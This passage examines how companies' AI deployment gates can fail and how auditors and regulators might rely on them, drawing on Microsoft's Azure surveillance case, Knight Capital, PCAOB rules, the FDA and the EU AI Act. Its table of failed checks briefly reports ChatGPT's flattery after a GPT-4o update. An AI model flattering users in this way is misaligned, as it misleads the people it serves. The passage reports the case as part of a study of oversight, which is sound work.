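On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had been storing large volumes of Palestinians' recorded phone calls in a separate area of Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged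 to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the military had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft had already reviewed the ministry's use of its technology after employees and the public raised concerns. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

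Neither limitation explains why Microsoft missed the phone recordings, which the Guardian reported were on Microsoft's own servers. The reason was a promise about privacy. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and in September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had looked at the ministry's content. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

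On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", but some of the supporting evidence was in Microsoft's own records. The first review also had access to company documents, but the investigators in the second had a specific unit, country and type of data to look for.

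The decision applied only to Microsoft's services. The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to another cloud company. Sources told the Guardian that the company was Amazon.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry without changing its findings and listed five follow-up steps. Microsoft is tightening its reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it will periodically reconsider how its policies apply as a project or political situation changes. It is also re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, giving staff more guidance, and letting them report concerns anonymously.

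The new reporting route may be the most useful of these steps, because staff who work with a customer can know the customer's purpose without opening its files. But that knowledge has to reach headquarters. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The head of the subsidiary and several governance managers have since left, which Microsoft's summary doesn't mention.

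None of the five steps adds an automatic limit on use, and it would be hard to design one that detected mass surveillance without reading the data. Microsoft could still use its billing records to decide when to question a customer. If a military customer added thousands of terabytes of storage and used translation heavily, Microsoft would have good reason to ask what it was doing, even though neither would prove a breach.

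### How the checks failed

| Case | Check | How it failed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | Microsoft reportedly did not wait for approval | Users |
| Microsoft's Beijing model, 2024 | Required safety test | Researchers forgot it | Microsoft, within hours |
| Grok's prompt, 2025 | Code review | Someone went around it | Users |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Automated tests, expert testers and a user trial | The measurements missed the fault | Users and OpenAI |
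| Azure surveillance data, 2025 | Terms of service | Microsoft acted after about three years of reported use | The Guardian's sources |

Bing, the Beijing model and the Grok prompt were apparently released without the required check, so a better test would have made no difference. The GPT-4o update went through every check, and everyone involved was following the process, so stricter permissions would not have helped.

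None of the five cases is a clear override of a blocked release. OpenAI's decision comes closest, because the company gave more weight to the trial results than to its testers' doubts, but no check had formally failed. Overrides may still be common, because they usually happen inside a company, between people who are allowed to make the decision, and may leave only a line in an internal log.

Microsoft's summary does include one case in which reviewers denied some requests. After the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the company gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, beyond its normal commercial agreements. People reviewed the requests individually, approving some and denying others despite great pressure to agree. Microsoft published neither the number of denials nor the reasons for them, so it's hard to judge how strict the process was.

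### Cases that stay private

Public cases make checks look less effective than they are, because checks that work rarely make news. If the bank's gate stops version 7, customers keep using version 6 and never hear about the problem, and the bank has little reason to announce that it almost released a bad chatbot. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety protocols "rarely seemed to slow anything down", but he was a former employee campaigning for stronger oversight, so he was not a neutral observer, and he may not have known about every delay.

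Undisclosed failures have the opposite effect. Grok's replies and ChatGPT's flattery were obvious to users. But if a bank skipped a fairness test and its credit model then refused too many applicants from one group, each applicant would see only their own refusal. Nobody outside the bank could easily notice the pattern, let alone trace it to the skipped test.

The number of public cases is therefore a very poor measure of how often companies skip checks. Suppose companies skip 1,000 required checks in a year, 1% of these skips cause harm that users notice, and the press reports half of those. The public would hear of five cases. It would also hear of five if companies skipped only 100 checks but 10% of the skips caused harm that users noticed.

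The five cases also come from three of the most closely watched companies in AI. These companies have millions of users, journalists who cover them full-time, and former employees whom newspapers want to interview. A hospital that adapts a small model has none of these, so a similar failure there could easily go unreported.

What the public knows about even well-known cases depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. Microsoft's first statements about both India and the Israeli ministry were wrong or incomplete, and it took journalists to reveal more. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation into the ministry, and Microsoft released a summary the following month. Outsiders usually learn more when a regulator can demand records, as happened after a faulty software release at the trading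 firm Knight Capital in 2012.

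## When auditors and regulators rely on a company's own checks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reason to demand Knight Capital's records after a disaster, but auditors have to decide whether to trust a company's automated checks before anything has visibly gone wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the US, and its *AS 2201* explains when they may rely on a check that software carries out. The standard covers financial reporting, so it could apply to a model that estimates a bank's loan losses but not to the bank's credit chatbot. Its conditions are still useful for judging a deployment gate.

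### When an auditor may rely on software

Fully automated checks don't generally fail through human error, so an auditor who has tested one may be able to skip the same tests the next year. The auditor first has to confirm that the check hasn't changed, and test again that the company's controls over who can access, change and run its programs are effective. Suppose the bank's gate blocks any credit model with a gap of more than five percentage points between two groups' approval rates. An auditor who tested the gate last year could rely on it this year, unless the data scientists can now edit the pipeline.

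The files that the check reads matter as much as its code. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates and produces wrong answers if somebody changes the table. The bank's gate depends in the same way on its pass mark and test data.

This shortcut suits stable software, particularly purchased programs whose code the customer can't change. The short program that compares a model's fingerprint with an approved list would easily qualify. The shortcut is less suited to the tests used to approve models for that list, because rotating the questions or replacing the model that grades the answers changes the check. A rented MLOps platform can also change without the customer doing anything, as GitHub's did when GitHub added the administrator bypass.

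Even an unchanged check can stop working when the business changes. The PCAOB describes a check that was designed for a file of positive amounts and is no longer effective once negative amounts appear. Similarly, a gate that tests a chatbot only with typed questions would be out of date as soon as customers could upload photographs. Auditors therefore have to repeat the full test from time to time.

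The PCAOB also ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading documents, and repeating the check. At the bank, an auditor learns much more by submitting a failing version to the gate than by asking whether anyone can release an untested model. Staff answers alone are not enough to conclude that a control works. A clean record isn't enough either, because even if the bank's chatbot has never harmed a customer, there may have been nothing for the gate to catch.

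Outside auditors may use tests done by other people, but not by people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The engineer who trained version 7 would be a poor choice to do the tests. The bank's internal auditors might be acceptable, but the riskier the control, the more of the testing the outside auditor has to do personally.

If a cloud provider runs part of the process, the bank's auditor can use a report by the provider's own auditor. The report has to include tests of the provider's controls over a stated period, because a description of their design is no evidence that they work. If the report relies on customers adding controls of their own, the bank's auditor also has to check that the bank added them. For example, a report showing that SageMaker reliably blocks deployment of unapproved model versions from the registry would be of little use if the bank still allowed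 models to be deployed directly from storage.

The PCAOB acknowledges that collusion or "improper management override" can defeat any of these controls, so auditors also assess what limits managers' power to override them. It also allows a control to count as effective even if it occasionally deviates from its design, because the aim is reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no large errors. This tolerance is harder to justify for a safety requirement, where a single prohibited release may cause all the harm the requirement is meant to prevent.

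### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it enters the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or appears to be a mistake or a duplicate. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand certain other legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

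Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's trouble began with a trading function that the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers that sent its orders. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and didn't retest it. If anyone had then switched the function on, it would have kept sending orders even after the original order was complete.

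In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on/off setting. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that should have used the new code activated the old function on the eighth server. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in about four million trades in 154 stocks.

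Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight also capped the prices of orders, but the cap didn't apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, which included all 212. The main monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and it depended on a person watching a screen that didn't show the limits.

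Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the disabled function, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated the old function there as well. Companies that release models often rely on rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Knight's experience suggests testing rollbacks too, including whether the old version still works with the current settings.

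Knight had also reviewed itself and concluded that it complied with the rule. The first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it responded with fixes for that one system. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required it to state that Knight's controls did comply. The chief executive didn't notice the drafting error.

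A list of deployment gates and a signed statement from a bank could easily mislead a regulator in the same way. Comparing the fingerprint of the code on each server with the approved one would have exposed Knight's mistake before trading began, which even a correctly worded certificate could not have done.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was under 3% of the more than $460 million Knight had already lost from the failure. Brokers have a strong reason of their own to make such limits work. A bank has less reason to care about a fairness gate, because most of the loss from a biased credit model falls on the applicants it wrongly refuses.

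FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists problems that its examiners still find at brokers. Some firms set limits unreasonably high for their business or exclude certain types of order. Others raise a limit temporarily without recording why or making sure it is reset. Some use a vendor's tool without understanding how it works, or let an exchange set their limits. The list doesn't show how common each problem is, but all the problems have close equivalents in MLOps platforms, such as a lenient pass mark, an approval policy that doesn't cover replacements, and an override that nobody switches off.

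FINRA's examples of good practice are just as relevant. Firms should check that their blocks trigger. If staff can release a blocked order, they should write down why, and a supervisor should separately review whether the reason was good. A bank could handle overrides the same way with very little new software.

### Bank examiners and generative AI

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US guidance on models in banks for 15 years. It asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understood the model, were independent of its developers and had enough influence to get changes made. This is stricter than separation of duties, which a second employee can satisfy by clicking "approve". A registry can record who made the challenge, but an examiner would have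 to judge whether that person understood the model and could have stopped it.

The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They will do so only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

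The guidance therefore covers the bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot. It may not cover the gate either, because it doesn't count rule-based software as a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A program that compares a score with a limit seems to fit that description. An examiner could still ask about the gate as part of the bank's controls over its credit model.

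The chatbot is still supervised. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI remains subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to every bank. In November 2026 the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess it. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", and the term doesn't refer to a more powerful kind of system.

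In its framework, the OCC (2026) lists 16 areas that an examiner may look at, including permitted use, testing, audit records and independent challenge. It suggests rating a system by what could happen if it failed, how much it can do alone and how closely people oversee it. So a simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That is a sensible basis for deciding which releases need a gate. But the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework doesn't create supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can ask how a bank stops an untested chatbot from being released, but a bank without a gate doesn't breach the framework.

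*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this material may affect more banks than the OCC's framework does. Many of those banks are small and rely on a vendor's default settings.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

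The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to relying on a company's own gate. A significant change to a medical device's software can require a new application to the FDA, which is slow for manufacturers that want to retrain a model regularly. Since a 2022 change in the law, manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

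For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The company could release a retrained version to hospitals if it met these criteria, but the plan would not cover a version that detected tumours.

The advantage of an FDA plan over most company gates is that the regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows whether the next version will meet it. In Paul and Nandy's formula for the EU, a provider can make the gate easier to pass by claiming less. An FDA plan leaves much less room for this because the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA to change the criteria. But the manufacturer still runs the tests, and the FDA doesn't see each result before release. The FDA is trusting the company to carry out a test the agency has reviewed,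 which is much safer than trusting one it has never seen.

### What a gate can prove under the EU's AI Act

Model registries and deployment gates can produce much of the evidence that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, though the Act doesn't mention either. The Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank's credit model would count as high-risk. A chatbot that only explains loan conditions probably would not, though one that helped assess applicants could.

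| Article | Duty | What a registry or gate could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand | The pass mark, when the bank set it, and each version's result | Whether the bank tested for the right risks |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Which version was approved and released, and when | What happened in use, which the endpoint or gateway has to log |
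| 17 | Have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing and for changes | Approvals, overrides and who made them | Changes made outside the pipeline |
| 43 | Complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release | The exact files and tests that the assessment covered | Whether the assessment was any good |

A gate is particularly useful for Article 9 because a pipeline can store the threshold with a date, which shows that nobody chose it after seeing the score. Banks can meet most of their duty under Article 17 by following existing EU rules on internal governance at financial companies. The quality of a bank's gate may therefore depend more on its banking supervisor than on an AI regulator.

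Under Article 43, the provider assesses most uses on the list itself, including credit scoring, without needing an outside body to agree. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also assess their own systems if they fully apply the EU's official standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through that product's approval process, which often involves a notified body too.

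A bank that builds its own credit model can thus write the tests, run them and declare that the model complies. Authorities can ask for the documents afterwards, and for the source code if they have exhausted other ways of checking. According to Paul and Nandy, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These fines give the bank a reason to be honest only if it thinks somebody might check.

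Paul and Nandy also write that these rules take full effect on 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should take its deadline from the current amended text of the Act rather than from papers that give only the original date.

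### When an update needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented don't count.

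Paul and Nandy argue that edits to prompts, rebuilt document collections, new adapters and longer inputs can all change a system's behaviour without clearly meeting this definition. In their example, a chatbot's rate of invented facts rises from 4% to 9% after an update to its documents, and nobody reassesses the chatbot because its weights haven't changed.

They are right that the definition is unclear for such cases, but go too far in concluding that this update would fall below the threshold. The Act's definition doesn't mention weights. If the extra errors meant that the system no longer met the Act's accuracy requirement, an unplanned document update could well be a substantial modification. A provider finds this out only by testing after the update. A company that treats document updates as routine may never run the test, and never learn that the law required a new assessment.

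A gate could close most of this gap by testing after every change to the prompt, documents or adapter, whether or not the change looks legally substantial. Lawyers could then consider the test results. The word "planned" is a separate problem, because a bank could state in its first assessment that it will "update prompts and documents as needed" and later argue that it had planned every change. The FDA can reject such a vague plan, but when a provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company reads the plan unless an authority asks for it.

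A possible answer is to assess the system continuously. The European standards organisation ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 008, for conformity assessments based on continuous auditing. An assessor would receive regular measurements from the running system and compare them with the requirements, instead of examining the credit model once. This suits systems that change every week much better than an annual visit does.

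Paul and Nandy identify two limits of TS 104 008. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't entitle a company to a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. A bank could follow it carefully and still have to prove compliance separately. It also doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment. Flaws in the data also weaken a continuous audit. If the bank's pipeline calculates the wrong fairness measure, the auditor will receive the wrong number every day.

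### Bills in the US Congress

US law has no general equivalent of the AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI by early December, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in how much the government would rely on companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

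The approval requirement would be the easiest to build into a deployment gate, since the software could block an endpoint from starting without the regulator's signature for that exact model version. The law's definition of release would determine whether the gate had to cover a company's internal use of a model as well as its release to the public. These proposals target the developers of the most advanced models, so they would probably have little effect on a bank that adapts a small downloaded model.

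### Four degrees of reliance

A regulator that wants to use a company's gate can check it in several ways. The table uses invented figures to compare the staffing each would need at a regulator responsible for 1,000 companies. It assumes that reviewing logs takes five working days a year per company, testing the gate takes ten, and checking attested results takes two. For the option of using full-time evaluators, it assumes two per company.

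| What the regulator does | Staff needed | Other main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the logs | About 23 | Companies have to keep usable records | Weak tests, and releases that left no record |
| Submits a model that should fail | About 45 | Building test models and a safe place to run them | Side routes that it didn't try, and overrides under pressure |
| Requires attested results | About 9 | Companies have to adapt their systems, and somebody has to approve the tests | A bad test, and changes to prompts or filters outside the attested bundle |
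| Places evaluators in the company | 2,000 | Security checks, and the risk of leaks | Whatever staff hide from them |

A registry's log takes little effort to read, but it omits unregistered models. A regulator would do better to ask the cloud provider for a list of every model the bank has run, and look for any without an approval. This comparison finds skipped checks that the bank doesn't know about. It wouldn't find an employee using a personal chatbot account, or a fairness test that always passes because somebody set a limit that is easy to meet.

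Submitting a deliberately bad model is equivalent to repeating the check, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest evidence. The regulator might alter a credit model so that it refuses too many applicants from one group, enter it as an ordinary version and see whether the gate blocks it. The regulator would have to do this where a gate failure couldn't affect real customers, but with the same rules and permissions as in production, to be sure of testing the gate that the bank uses.

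One blocked model is weak evidence that the gate works. If each attempt were an independent trial, ten blocks out of ten would still be consistent with a gate that lets through about a quarter of bad models. But a simple rule doesn't behave randomly, so submitting the same bad model ten times would reveal almost nothing more than submitting it once. The regulator would learn more by testing ten different faults, such as a failing score, a missing result, an expired test, or files changed after the test. It should also vary the faults from year to year, just as the PCAOB tells auditors to make their tests unpredictable.

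This kind of test shows little about what happens after the block, because managers in a drill are not under pressure to meet a launch date they have promised customers. The regulator can get some idea from past overrides, if the company recorded them.

Attested results would let a regulator check many companies with few staff, and the extra computation is no longer a serious obstacle on newer chips. The regulator's work would shift to deciding which tests to accept. If it approves one fairness test for every credit model in the country, a mistake in that test affects every bank. Attestation also covers only the versions that companies submit, so the regulator would still need the cloud provider's list to find the others.

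Evaluators inside a company can ask why somebody overrode a block and read the discussion that led to it. Before the GPT-4o release, they might have heard the doubts of OpenAI's expert testers, which an outsider with only the test scores would not have known about. Placing two evaluators in each of 1,000 companies is unrealistic, but placing two at each of five developers of the most advanced models would take ten people, a small expense compared with the possible harm. Evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its view of what is acceptable, so a regulator would have to rotate them and lose some of their knowledge each time.

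For an ordinary bank, the best value is probably to compare logs every year and test the gate every few years, or sooner after a major pipeline change. Neither requires new technology. A regulator that cannot get the cloud provider's records or permission to run the test should say so openly, because issuing a favourable report anyway would give the public false confidence. The PCAOB's rules require an auditor who faces restrictions like these to withdraw or state that no opinion is possible.

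### For and against relying on the gate

The best argument for using companies' own gates is that nobody else can keep up with the changes. The advisory company in Paul and Nandy's trial changed its prompt template three times in eight weeks. At that rate it would make about 20 changes a year, and an inspector who visited annually would see only the latest version. With 1,000 such companies, a regulator would have to examine about 20,000 changes a year to prompts alone. Software in the pipeline can test each one for little more than the cost of computing.

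A gate can also record each decision as it happens. Staff who reconstruct a decision from memory a year later will probably get some of it wrong, and they have an incentive to remember the process as more careful than it was.

But the company usually writes the test, sets the pass mark and decides when to override the result, and it can weaken each of these without breaking a rule. More frequent checks don't help if they all measure the wrong thing, and a regulator that relies on them may look less closely than it would with no gate. Knight's compliance reviews had roughly this effect on Knight itself.

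A regulator can take away some of a company's control over its own checks. It could set the minimum pass mark, supply some of the test questions and require companies to report each override within a few days. It could also require approval from outside the company before anyone switches off certain checks, as Microsoft does with its content filters. The rules would need an emergency exception, but the company would have to explain each use of it.

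An official test has its own risks. Companies will train their models to pass it, and a company whose approved model harms people will point out that it met the regulator's standard. A fixed test is also slow to change when a new kind of failure appears. Publishing the general requirement but keeping the questions secret would help prevent companies from training to the test. Legislators can also state in law that passing the test doesn't excuse a company from responsibility for harm.

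How far auditors and regulators can reasonably rely on a gate also depends on what it is used to show. A well-protected gate can give good evidence that the bank tested the version it released and that the score met the limit. It gives weaker evidence that the model treats customers fairly, because that depends on the test. Similarly, the PCAOB requires auditors to examine the important figures in a company's accounts directly, even when the company's controls look excellent. A regulator could likewise test a sample of running models with its own questions, even at companies whose gates have been reliable so far.
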